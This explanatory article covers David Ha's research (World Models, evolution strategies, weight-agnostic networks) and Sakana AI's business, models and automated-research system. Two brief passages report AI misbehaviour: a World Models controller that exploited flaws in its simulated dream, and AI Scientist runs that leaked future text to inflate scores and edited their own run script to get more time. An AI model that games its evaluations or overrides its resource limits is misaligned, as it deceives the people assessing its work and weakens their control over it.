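# David Ha on nature-inspired AI and automated AI scientists

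## David Ha's career and his research before Sakana AI

David Ha, who posts online as hardmaru, is an AI researcher and the chief executive of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company he founded in 2023 with Llion Jones and Ren Ito. Earlier he traded derivatives at Goldman Sachs, wrote an anonymous blog about machine learning, and then spent six and a half years at Google. His papers from Google are mostly about small neural networks, which he often trained by simulated evolution and sometimes inside a simulation that another network had learned. Sakana AI started from the same interests and the idea that many small models working together might do what rivals attempt with ever larger ones.

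### From the trading floor to Google Brain

Ha described his early career in *How an anonymous blog during the neural network winter* (2024), a podcast by Lux Capital, the venture-capital firm that had just led Sakana AI's $30 million seed round. He studied engineering science at the University of Toronto and worked on control systems and neural networks in a lab near that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. Ha recalls that no one cared about Hinton at the time. Ha graduated a few years after the dot-com crash, when technical jobs were scarce. He was drawn into finance by a library book on pricing derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) that had C++ code in its appendix. According to a speaker's biography at Deep Learning JP, he became a managing director at Goldman Sachs and co-ran its fixed-income trading business in Japan.

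Trading taught Ha to distrust tidy models. Textbook theory treats prices as a random walk with well-behaved noise, and he was working on a trading desk when that model failed badly in the financial crisis. A bank of Goldman's size also moves the price whenever it buys or sells, so the trader is part of the system he is trying to predict. Ha thinks machine learning has the same problem, because benchmarks hold the environment fixed even though agents in the real world keep changing the environment they act in.

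Ha bought lunch in the same tower for two years and earned enough loyalty points for free entry to a private library above the trading floor. He spent his lunch breaks there reading about machine learning and evolution, which contributed to his blog, otoro.net, named after a cut of tuna. He wrote his experiments in JavaScript, which runs in any web browser, and posted them there unsigned.

His preference for demos over tables of results goes back to that time. He told Lux Capital that readers who can play with a model will find where it breaks, and that the researcher may not enjoy this but learns from it. With one laptop he could not compete on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition test, so he worked on ideas that nobody had tried. Professional researchers seldom do this. Ha's explanation is that they are the students who got the top grades, then the right professor, then the most citations,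 and that they see a benchmark score as the next grade. Hobbyists are not in that competition. His example is model merging, which builds a new model by combining the weights of existing ones. Someone blends two image generators for no good reason and posts the result because it looks cool, and other people develop it further. Ha is not a neutral judge of the value of blogs, since he got his own job through one. He also sees value in benchmark work, because he thinks a million small improvements can add up to breakthroughs.

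Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, wrote to Ha about a post on evolving the wiring of neural networks. Doug Eck, who had started Google's Magenta project on machine learning and creativity, wrote about his more artistic experiments. Both urged Ha, who was blogging anonymously, to apply for the Google Brain Residency, a training programme that was opening to people without the usual doctorate. He joined it in California in 2016, then moved back to Japan in 2018 to start a small Brain team in Tokyo. After Google he became head of research at Stability AI, the London start-up known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Bloomberg Tax's *Stability AI Head of Research Resigns From Startup* (2023) reported that he resigned in June 2023, in the same weeks that the company let go its chief operating officer, Ren Ito. Llion Jones, the third founder of Sakana AI, came from Google, where he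 had co-written the paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models.

Ha worked on varied projects at Google. HyperNetworks (2016) is a method in which one neural network produces the weights of another. Sketch-RNN (2017), trained on thousands of human sketches, draws cats, crabs and other common things stroke by stroke. He also helped release datasets of old Japanese cursive characters for testing image recognition. EvoJAX, a software toolkit he co-wrote, runs evolutionary search on the fast chips that deep learning uses.

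### Neural networks, rewards and evolution

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Training means finding good weights. The usual method, backpropagation, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Together, these values form the gradient, which the training program uses to repeatedly adjust the weights by small amounts to reduce the error.

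In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, collects a numerical reward, and searches by trial and error for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects the most reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for moving a mug towards the sink and loses some for breaking it. There is no list of correct answers to measure an error against, and a useful gradient is hard to obtain. If the only reward arrives at the end of a long game, there is no indication of which of a thousand moves earned it.

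An evolution strategy improves a solution without using gradients. It tries many random variations, keeps those that score best, and repeats. *A Visual Guide to Evolution Strategies* (2017), a post on Ha's blog, explains CMA-ES, the variant he prefers for small networks. The algorithm draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud around a central solution, scores each, and takes (in Ha's simplified account) the best quarter. Their average becomes the centre of the next cloud. The next cloud's shape depends on where they lie relative to the old centre, so the cloud stretches when the good candidates are all far off in one direction and shrinks when they are close by. Tracking the shape takes a lot of computation for large networks, because the number of quantities to track grows with the square of the number of weights. Ha likes the method for up to about a thousand weights and finds it usable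 up to ten thousand if he is patient. He also concedes that evolution "vastly underperforms" gradient methods on many problems where good gradients exist. That limit shaped the design of his best-known paper.

### World Models

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next, so that the agent can plan or practise inside it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural-network researcher in Switzerland, had published such designs since 1990. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) implemented the idea with modern tools and tested it on raw images from two video games. They put nearly all the weights into parts that backpropagation can train without any reward, and used evolution to train the very small remaining part.

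The vision part takes a frame of the game, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and compresses it into a short code *z*: 32 numbers in the car-racing game. It trains by rebuilding the frame from the code. The memory part is a recurrent network, one that carries an internal state *h* from each time step to the next. From the current code, the agent's action and *h*, it predicts the next code. Its output is a probability distribution, a mixture of five bell curves, because a game can branch: a monster shoots or it doesn't, and a single averaged guess would describe neither case. The controller chooses the action with one line of arithmetic,

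*a* = *W* [*z*, *h*] + *b*

where *W* is a table of weights and *b* a set of constants. For car racing the controller has 867 parameters, against 4.3 million in the vision part and 422,000 in the memory part.

In the racing game, the agent steers, accelerates and brakes on randomly generated tracks seen from above. Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 runs of an agent acting at random, then trained the vision and memory parts on the recordings, each in under an hour on a single graphics chip. Neither part received the reward. CMA-ES then evolved the controller in the real game, with 64 candidates per generation and 16 drives per candidate. The game counts as solved at an average score of 900 over 100 tracks. The controller scored 906 ± 21, and Ha and Schmidhuber knew of no earlier agent that had solved the game. The best score on the public leaderboard was 838, and earlier deep reinforcement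 learning agents had scored 591 to 652.

When they hid the memory state from the controller, the score fell to 632 ± 251 and the car wobbled through sharp corners. Adding a layer to the controller raised the score to 788 ± 141. These results suggest that the car needed prediction to drive steadily, though a later result of Ha's somewhat weakens that interpretation. In 2019, he and Adam Gaier evolved a controller that received only the vision code, with no memory, and it scored 893 ± 74.

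The second game was a scenario in the shooter Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, the agent can step left or right, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average of 750 counts as solving the game. Here the memory part also predicts whether the agent dies in the next frame, so it can replace the game by receiving each action, sampling the next code and checking for death. Ha and Schmidhuber call this simulation the agent's dream. The controller evolved entirely inside the dream, then survived an average of 1,092 steps in the real game.

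### How the controller exploited its dream

In some early runs, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters in the dream from ever shooting, and when a fireball did begin to form, a certain movement made it vanish. No such trick exists in Doom. The memory part only approximated the game, and the controller had evolved to exploit the errors in that approximation. It also read the state *h*, which gave it access to the simulated game's inner workings, whereas a human player sees only the screen.

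Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this problem by making the dream less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much the memory part's samples vary. At a low temperature the dream runs almost the same way every time, while at a high one fireballs swerve and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. They evolved controllers at five temperatures, then ran each one 100 times in the real game.

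| Temperature | Steps survived in the dream | Steps survived in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

An agent that moves at random lasts 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers with near-perfect dream scores had learned nothing useful. At temperature 0.1, the agent had nothing to dodge, so it didn't even need to cheat. The monsters in that dream never shoot, whatever the agent does, because the sampling never jumps to the part of the mixture in which fireballs form.

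The best temperature is also hard to pick from scores in the dream, because they only fall as the temperature rises and don't show that 1.15 will transfer better than 1.00 or 1.30. So although the controller trained entirely in simulation, choosing the simulation's temperature required testing agents in the real game.

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the test instead of doing the intended task, and Dharna and colleagues consider agents trained by reinforcement learning exceptionally prone to it. When the flaw lies in a learned simulation, the usual name is model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces that phrase partly to *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of Ha and Schmidhuber's work, and gives it an exact definition. Write *J*(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect in the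 real environment, with later rewards discounted, and *J*′(π) for the same quantity in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

*J*(π) > *J*(π′) and *J*′(π′) > *J*′(π).

In the dream environment generated by the model, the fireball trick (π′) scored higher than actually dodging the fireballs (π), but in the real environment it scored lower.

The main theorem concerns any set of policies that leaves room for small adjustments in every direction. On such a set, every imperfect model is exploitable, with two exceptions: the model ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or either the model or reality ranks them all equally. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not help, but a short horizon does. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most δ at any step, and the designer can tolerate ranking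 errors of size ε. Then the model is safe as long as the effective planning horizon, in steps, stays below √(ε/δ). For this guarantee to cover a horizon ten times as long, the model must be a hundred times as accurate. With Doom's 750 steps as the horizon and a tolerance of 75 steps, δ must stay under about 0.013%. This is a sufficient condition for the worst case, and the proofs cover only environments with finitely many states, so a Doom dream may be useful without being that accurate. Ha and Schmidhuber's dream was clearly less accurate than that, since it could not keep track of the number of monsters.

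Later work tried to address the limits of *World Models*. Its vision part trains without knowing the task, so it reproduced the brick pattern on Doom's walls but missed road tiles that mattered in the racing game. Training on recordings of random play is enough only where random play reaches most of the game. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed but did not test a loop in which the agent acts, collects new data, improves its model and trains again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits them with the first system to make this sort of dreaming work at scale from pixels, and places the Dreamer systems, which train vision and memory together, in the same line. Ha co-wrote a 2019 forerunner of Dreamer with Danijar Hafner. The survey also traces the architecture to Schmidhuber's work of 1990 and says that only the toolkit was new.

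### Bodies, wiring and shuffled senses

Ha and Schmidhuber had deliberately kept their controller tiny. Ha's liking for tight limits gave a podcast from his Google years its title, TWIML AI's *The Benefit of Bottlenecks in Evolving Artificial Intelligence with David Ha*. In his next papers, he kept the simple tasks and the population-based search but changed what the search could alter.

Researchers usually give a simulated robot a fixed body and train only its policy. In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, Ha (2018) put the body's measurements in the same list of numbers as the policy's weights and searched over both at once. For the four-legged Ant robot, this added 36 numbers for the lengths and thicknesses of the leg parts, each of which could vary by 75% either way. The search method is closely related to an evolution strategy. It draws 192 candidates per generation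 and weights all of them by score, rather than keeping only the best, so it also uses the bad candidates to work out which directions to avoid. The search gave the Ant longer, thinner legs, and its average score over ten runs rose from 3139 to 5267.

As Ha says himself, a robot that can redesign its legs will obviously do better, but in his experiments it also learned faster. On a difficult course with pits and obstacles, a two-legged walker with a fixed body took 40 hours to solve the task, and one with an adjustable body took 12. That comparison comes from a single run of each, though the average scores over ten runs also favour the adjustable body, 326 to 300. When Ha added a reward for small legs, the walker managed an easier course with 8% of the original leg area. *Jointly Learning to Construct and Control Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already trained body and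 policy together some months earlier, on the Ant robot that Ha also used. Ha's method only resizes the parts of an existing body, and he notes that without the 75% limit on resizing it may produce unrealistic designs.

In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) asked how much of a skill can come from a network's wiring alone. They took inspiration from animals that have abilities from birth, such as ducklings, which can swim soon after hatching. Their search starts with networks that have almost no connections. It mutates them by adding a unit, adding a connection or changing a unit's activation function, and it never trains the weights. Instead, all connections in a network share one weight, and the search tests each network with six values of that weight between −2 and 2. Networks that perform well on average survive, and the ranking usually also favours those with fewer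 connections.

| Task and network | One shared random weight | One shared tuned weight | All weights trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pole swing-up, evolved wiring | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Pole swing-up, standard wiring | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Two-legged walker, evolved wiring | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Two-legged walker, standard wiring | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Car racing, evolved wiring | 375 | 608 | 893 |
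| Car racing, standard wiring | −85 | −37 | 906 |

The evolved walker can move forward with a single tuned weight and 210 connections, compared with 2,804 connections in the standard network. Another evolved network with one tuned weight classified the MNIST handwritten digits with 91.9% accuracy, about the same as linear regression and well below the 99.3% of a small conventional image network.

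The term "weight agnostic" is a little too strong, however. When each connection gets its own random weight, the evolved networks mostly fail, and the pole score drops from 515 to 57. Consistency between the weights, especially in sign, matters a great deal. Gaier and Ha had begun with separate random weights and had no success until a bug in their code gave every connection the same random value. The poles then balanced and the walkers walked, and their method grew out of trying to understand why. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) later succeeded with separate random weights by picking out a good subnetwork from a large random network. But the choice of subnetwork depends on the particular weights, so that result isn't weight agnostic either.

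*The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (Tang and Ha, 2021) explores collective intelligence, ability that arises from many simple parts working together, as in an ant colony. An ordinary neural network expects each input in a fixed place. Yujin Tang and Ha instead gave each input its own copy of one small network. Each copy receives only its input and the agent's last action, and must infer from them what kind of signal the input is. An attention mechanism, the central operation of the Transformer, combines the copies' outputs into a weighted sum. The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so shuffling the inputs cannot change the result.

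On a pole-balancing task with five inputs, shuffling the inputs cut an ordinary network's score from 593 to 38. Tang and Ha's agent went from 472 to 471, and it still scored 461 with five channels of pure noise added. The agent scored lower than the ordinary network on unshuffled inputs because the network copies that process its inputs spend the first moments of each run identifying them. This hurts performance more when the inputs are shuffled repeatedly. In the video game Pong, with the screen cut into 196 patches and scrambled once, the agent won by 21 points, the maximum margin, but it lost by 10 when the patches were scrambled again every 100 steps.

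The method had an unplanned benefit in the car-racing game. When Tang and Ha replaced the green background with pictures the agent had never seen, it kept driving on most of them. It scored 661 against a background of Japanese woodblock prints, where an earlier attention-based agent scored −107. A version of that earlier agent trained with randomised images tied with Tang and Ha's agent on the woodblock prints and beat it on a picture of Mount Fuji, 709 to 503, but failed on another background where theirs scored 646. The networks were small, but evolving them took a lot of computing: about three days on 256 processors for the pole-balancing agent, and ten days for the racing agent.

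## Ha's case against relying on scale, and his plan for Japan

When Sakana AI started in July 2023, the leading AI companies were relying on scaling: larger models, more data and more computing power. In an AFP interview two years later for The Star's *Top Japan start-up Sakana AI touts nature-inspired tech*, Ha said that everyone in AI was "kind of doing the same thing", building a gigantic model and using up energy. He thought a new company was unlikely to succeed that way, especially in Japan, where the resources to run power-hungry data centres are scarce. *Sakana* is Japanese for fish, and the company's logo shows a red fish swimming away from the others.

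### Intelligence from scarcity

Ha gave his fullest recent statement of his argument in the talk that opened a Tokyo symposium in October 2026, which Sakana AI (2026) published as part of an edited record. He said that today's AI grows through abundance, whereas biological intelligence came out of scarcity, because evolution favours whatever does more with less. He cited the brain, language and culture as evidence. He also recalled that his search over robot bodies produced a small insect-like walker when he penalised size and energy use, but a giant with no brain that fell over towards the goal when he set no limits.

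Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* applies to Japan the idea that constraints can spur innovation. Japan became a manufacturing power without abundant natural resources by redesigning the factory floor, so Sakana AI calls building AI there "the ultimate design constraint". Ha uses the same reasoning when he says that limits on chip sales may push China to build its own chips.

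Ha, a former trader, often says that foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and used for many tasks, lose value faster than almost any other financial asset in history. If so, a company that spends a fortune on one model has little time to earn it back. He also thinks that intelligence lies in the group rather than the individual, as in a school of fish, so a group of models may do what no single member can.

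The biological part of Ha's argument is the weakest. Nearly all organisms live with scarcity, and very few have evolved large brains. Evolution was also a large-scale search, which ran through countless animals over hundreds of millions of years. In 2025, when it announced its second large funding round, Sakana AI conceded that it is "debatable whether such constraints are a requirement for intelligence to emerge". The falling robot shows only that a search without limits will find a loophole, and Ha closed that one by adding a penalty. A rich laboratory can add such a penalty whenever it likes and still have chips that a poor one can't get.

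Ha's argument works better as business advice. A company that is short of computing power should look for methods in which computing power matters less, and Sakana's first well-known result came from such a method.

### Evolutionary Model Merge

Hobbyists who merged models chose the proportions by intuition. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, published in 2024, Takuya Akiba, Ha and three colleagues used an evolution strategy to set them. To make a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, they started with Shisa Gamma, which handles Japanese well but is poor at mathematics, and with WizardMath and Abel, which do mathematics in English. All three are retrained versions of the same model, Mistral 7B, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the others.

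The first method mixes weights. For each layer *l* of the network, the merged weights are

θ*ₗ* = θ*ₗ*(Mistral) + Σ*ᵢ* *w*(*i*, *l*) · τ*ₗ*(*i*)

where τ*ₗ*(*i*) is the difference between source model *i* and Mistral in that layer, and *w*(*i*, *l*) sets how much of it to add. Before adding the differences, the method discards a share of them and settles cases in which two source models moved the same weight in opposite directions. CMA-ES, the algorithm that evolved the controller in *World Models*, searches for the best mixing and discarding rates in every layer. It scores each candidate on 1,069 Japanese mathematics problems. None of this involves gradients or further training.

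The second method evolves the path that data takes through the layers and leaves the weights unchanged. Akiba and colleagues put the 64 layers of two models in a sequence and repeated it three times, giving 192 slots. The search switches each slot on or off, so there are 2¹⁹² possible paths. It also tunes scaling factors where data passes between layers that were not connected in training, because the output of one may be too large or too small for the next.

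They tested the results on 250 other problems. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

| Model | Parameters | Japanese mathematics (%) | General Japanese tests (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shisa Gamma (source) | 7 billion | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (source) | 7 billion | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (source) | 7 billion | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Merged weights | 7 billion | 52.0 | 70.5 |
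| Evolved path | 10 billion | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both methods | 10 billion | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| Japanese StableLM | 70 billion | 17.2 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 78.8 | – |

The model with merged weights solved 130 of the 250 problems, compared with 75 for the best source model. The merged model also beat a Japanese model ten times its size on both measures. Sacra's *EvoLLM-JP 7B Outperforms 70B* adds that a model this small is much easier for companies to run and adapt. Adding the evolved path to the merged weights solved only eight more problems, which could be chance, and lowered the general Japanese score.

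Part of the improvement comes from the scoring rule, because WizardMath and Abel got no credit for correct answers if they reasoned in English. The merged model still meets the goal of doing mathematics in Japanese. It is harder to judge how much money merging saves. According to a caption in JST's *Can Tokyo be a global hub for AI development?* (2025), an interview with Ito by Japan's science and technology agency, the merged model's accuracy is close to that of a large model built from scratch. But somebody had already paid to train Mistral, and merging can only combine skills that the source models have.

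Sakana has also tried to make individual models more efficient. TinySwallow, a Japanese chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters, works offline, so a user's text never leaves the device. Sakana trained it to imitate a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that is about twenty times larger.

Continuous Thought Machines are a new network design in which each artificial neuron uses its own small model to process inputs over time. The network represents information through patterns of synchronized firing between neurons. Sakana AI (2026) presents the design as part of a search for alternatives to the Transformer, whose current versions still produce made-up facts, fail in unfamiliar situations and use a lot of energy.

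### Making rival companies' models cooperate

Mixing weights requires access to them, and the companies with the strongest models keep theirs secret. AB-MCTS, a method that Akiba and other Sakana researchers published in 2025 without Ha, only needs to send models questions and read their answers. It builds a tree of scored attempts at a problem. At each step it can either generate a new answer (going wider) or improve an existing one (going deeper). To choose, the program keeps a probability distribution for each option's score, draws a random number from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. Promising options therefore get most of the model calls, and uncertain ones still get some. The version for several models chooses the model in the same way, so it learns during the search which one suits the problem.

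The researchers tested AB-MCTS on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The models wrote programs to carry out the rule, and a program's score was the share of examples it got right. With 250 calls per puzzle, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 23% when asked repeatedly and 27.5% with AB-MCTS. Adding Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to AB-MCTS raised this to just over 30%. In some cases, another model corrected a wrong program that o4-mini had written.

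This is good evidence for Ha's school-of-fish idea, because the number of calls was the same each time. But a puzzle counted as solved if any of the 250 attempts was right. The official rules allow two attempts, and when the system had to pick its best two, it solved about 19% of the puzzles, because it sometimes failed to pick a right answer it had found.

Sakana Fugu, launched in mid-2026, is a commercial product in which models cooperate. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, it is a language model trained to call other models, including copies of itself. A customer sends one request, and Fugu either answers it or divides the work among a team, checks the results and combines them. Fugu builds on two research systems, TRINITY and the Conductor. In TRINITY, a small coordinator picks a model at each turn and assigns it the role of thinker, worker or verifier. The part of the coordinator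 that makes these choices has about 10,000 weights, and the researchers trained it with a variant of CMA-ES. TRINITY scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and did better than any of the models it called. The Conductor learned by reinforcement learning to write instructions for the models and to decide which of them see each other's work.

Sakana AI rated Fugu Ultra, the stronger version, level with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on engineering, science and reasoning tests, although Fugu could call neither model. In the company's own trials on tasks such as chess and mechanical design, Fugu beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A later version for security work, Fugu-Cyber, scored 86.9% on CyberGym, which tests whether AI can reproduce known software flaws. Sakana AI (2026) notes that the announcement gave no baseline scores, so the figure doesn't show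 how much cooperation between models adds. A team also makes more calls than a single model. The AB-MCTS experiment is more informative because it held the number of calls fixed.

In Sakana AI's *From Japan, Products the World Will Use*, Sota Omura, the company's head of product, gives a theoretical reason to expect such gains. He cites a 2004 theorem by the economist Lu Hong and the complexity scientist Scott Page, which shows that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of more capable but similar ones. Omura acknowledges that the theorem has many critics. One of its assumptions is that some member of the group can always improve an imperfect solution. Language models have learned from much of the same text, so they may well all get stuck on the same imperfect solutions.

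### The case for scale

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods using more computation keep overtaking the clever ideas researchers build into AI. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published by OpenAI researchers in 2020, quantified the benefit of more computation. A model's prediction error fell in proportion to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the computing power used in training, so ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%. Improving models this way is expensive, but the gains are predictable, which makes it possible to raise billions for the next model.

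Ito told JST that progress from adding data and computing power had begun to slow, and that attention was shifting to models that interact and reason. Two years later, the strongest public models still come from the companies with the most computing power. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. Reasoning also seems to take a lot of computing power, judging by the 250 calls per puzzle.

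Sakana depends on this spending. AB-MCTS and Fugu call large models from other companies, and The AI Scientist, its system for automating research, writes better papers when it runs on a better model. If nobody paid for the large models, Sakana would have much less to combine. Ha's methods are also largely consistent with *The Bitter Lesson*, though they use the computing power at a different stage. Sutton names search as one of the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and evolution is a form of search.

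Akiba, now Sakana's chief scientist, also spoke at the symposium. In the talk, which Sakana AI published, he agrees completely that the race is about who has more chips, but says people misunderstand what the chips are for. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing for final training runs. Most of the rest went on trial and error. He therefore describes progress as computing power multiplied by research efficiency, meaning how much a team learns from each experiment. By that formula, a laboratory with a hundredth of a rival's computing power must learn a hundred times as much from each unit of computing to keep up. Akiba believes researchers differ widely in how efficiently they learn, but the large companies also hire good ones.

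### How fast models lose value

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, from September 2026, is relevant to Ha's financial argument. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today will cost under $8 in a year and about 60 cents in two. Some costs have fallen even faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

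Cheaper hardware explains little of this. Schmidhuber, who became Sakana's chief scientific adviser in September 2026, told the symposium that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, or only about 1.6 times cheaper each year. Most of the fall must come from better models and software, which is consistent with Akiba's view that the race is largely about research.

So Ha's remark is right about any fixed level of ability. But training a leading model may still be a good investment, because its owner can charge a high price while it leads and use the income to train the next one. Epoch AI's figure measures the cost of using models, and the cost of training them may fall at a different rate. This matters for Ha's plans because he has since decided to train a model.

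### What happens if a provider withdraws

Ha told AFP that if a provider turned off its models, a system that combines several models could continue to operate, though perhaps "with slightly lower performance at the beginning". By the time Fugu appeared, Sakana AI could point to a real case, the export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, as proof that access can disappear overnight. It promised that Fugu would route around such disruptions.

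The promise is believable for the loss of one provider. Fugu reached its launch scores without Fable or Mythos. The Conductor was also trained with randomly chosen groups of models, so it had to learn to work with whichever models were available.

A government, however, can restrict several providers at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, and an export rule covering all three would take away most of the strongest models. That would leave open-weight models, which users can keep once they have downloaded them, and any models Sakana had made itself. At launch, Sakana said it still planned to add both kinds in the coming months. A direct test of Ha's reply would be to remove every American model from Fugu and measure how far its scores fall. Customers also become newly dependent on Sakana, because they reach all their models through it.

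### Three pillars and the Sawara models

Ha's answer to the larger risk is a plan for what he calls Japanese AI sovereignty, Japan's ability to build and run AI on its own terms. At the symposium, he said the plan has three pillars. Pre-training, in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, lets Japan build the technology from scratch. Post-training adapts a trained model to Japanese values. Orchestration combines the world's best models with Sakana's own. Fugu covers orchestration, and the Namazu models, which Sakana makes by retraining open models from abroad, cover post-training.

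Sakana already has a considerable role in Japan. Its 2025 funding round raised about $200 million and valued it at $2.7 billion. It builds banking AI for its partners Daiwa Securities and Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group, which is also an investor. In November 2026 it set up a subsidiary, Sakana Defense, to expand its existing work for the defence ministry. Although its mission is focused on Japan, its shareholders include the American companies Google and Nvidia, as well as In-Q-Tel, which invests for the US government. *Sakana AI Eyeing Japan, U.S. IPO in Autumn 2027* (2026) reports that it may list its shares in both Japan and the United States.

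In its 2025 funding announcement, Sakana AI compared training another large model from scratch to reinventing the wheel, and said that Japan should focus on post-training. It reversed that position at the October 2026 symposium, where it announced Sawara, a series of language models that it will train from scratch. Under Akiba's timetable, the company will start training Sawara Small in December 2026 and release its weights in spring 2027, if all goes well. A larger model is to follow.

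*Sakana AI CEO 称基础模型为贬值最快资产* (杨, 2026) summarises a CNBC interview in which Ha explained the change. He said the company deliberately avoided large models when it started, but training one from scratch is now becoming feasible. According to *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026), he told TechCrunch that pre-training was the only thing Sakana still lacked to be a "full-stack company". Akiba adds that good data, training recipes and software are easier to get than before. Full control of a model would also help the company's RSI Lab, which studies how AI can improve itself.

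The best technical argument for Sawara comes from two of Sakana's other projects. JFinBench, a benchmark that Sakana AI built from six Japanese financial qualification exams, includes questions on tax and accounting rules. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro reportedly matches OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the main international benchmarks, but it scored about 10 points lower on this one. Models failed mostly because they didn't know the Japanese rules, and seldom because of the arithmetic. Retraining may not give them that knowledge. Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model, built on one of Nvidia's, that beat an Nvidia model four times its size on the average of 25 tests. It did best at web research and reading long documents, but improved little on questions it had to answer from memory.

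So a country that wants a model to know its institutions well has some reason to control what the model learns from the start. A small model can also store fewer facts, so Sawara Small may run into the same limit as Namazu Small.

Sawara fits Ha's argument from constraints if it stays small and specialised, but it fits his financial argument badly, because it will lose value as fast as any other model and Sakana will have paid for it. The better justification is Ito's statement to JST in 2025 that the ability to develop AI is what matters most for a country. A team that has trained one model can apply its skills to the next, even after the first is obsolete. Sawara would also give Fugu a model that no foreign government can switch off, although training its successors will still require chips, a market that Nvidia, an American company, dominates.

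## The AI Scientist and whether AI research can be automated

If progress depends on how much a team learns from each experiment, as Akiba argues, a small laboratory has a lot to gain from a system that runs experiments itself. Sakana AI and university partners released one in August 2024. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) described how it generates ideas for machine-learning research, tests them, and writes and reviews papers on the results, for less than $15 a paper. They called it the first comprehensive framework for fully automatic scientific discovery, but advised against taking its results at face value and suggested treating the papers as hints of ideas worth pursuing.

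*Nature* published the work in March 2026, with stronger evidence than before. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reported that one of the system's papers had passed the first round of peer review at a workshop. Ha was a senior author of both this paper and the earlier one. According to the paper's list of contributions, Chris Lu had the original idea, while Ha gave overall guidance and technical advice and oversaw public communication.

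### From an idea to a reviewed paper

The 2024 version starts from a template, a small working program written by a person. One template trains a tiny Transformer on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes. A language model then proposes changes to the experiment by varying the ideas in a growing archive, so it plays the role that random mutation plays in an evolution strategy. The model writes an experimental plan for each idea and scores the idea for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for up to ten rounds and discards ideas too close to published work.

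Next, a coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs up to five experiments in order. If a program crashes, Aider receives the error message and can try again up to four times. It writes notes after each experiment, as in a laboratory journal. The system uses the notes and plots to fill in a blank conference paper section by section, then looks for references and corrects formatting errors. Finally, the Automated Reviewer scores the paper.

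With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four language models tested, the system turned 83 of 154 ideas into finished papers. These scored between 3.4 and 4.1 on average, depending on the topic, while a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading conference, averages about 6. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and topic yielded any paper with a 6, so the preprint abstract's statement that the system can produce papers above the acceptance threshold describes only the very best of the output.

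The team went through one paper in detail. Its main numbers matched the experimental logs, but it described a rise in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement. It also named the wrong graphics chips. Some of the language-modelling ideas scored well by leaking future text to the model that was supposed to predict it, much as the controller in *World Models* had exploited its dream. In some runs, the system edited its own run script to get more time.

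### Searching a tree of experiments

The first version ran its experiments in a single sequence, so a poor early experiment affected everything after it. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sequence with a tree of experiments and removed the need for a template. It begins with something like a paper's abstract, checks the literature while it develops the idea, and writes code from scratch.

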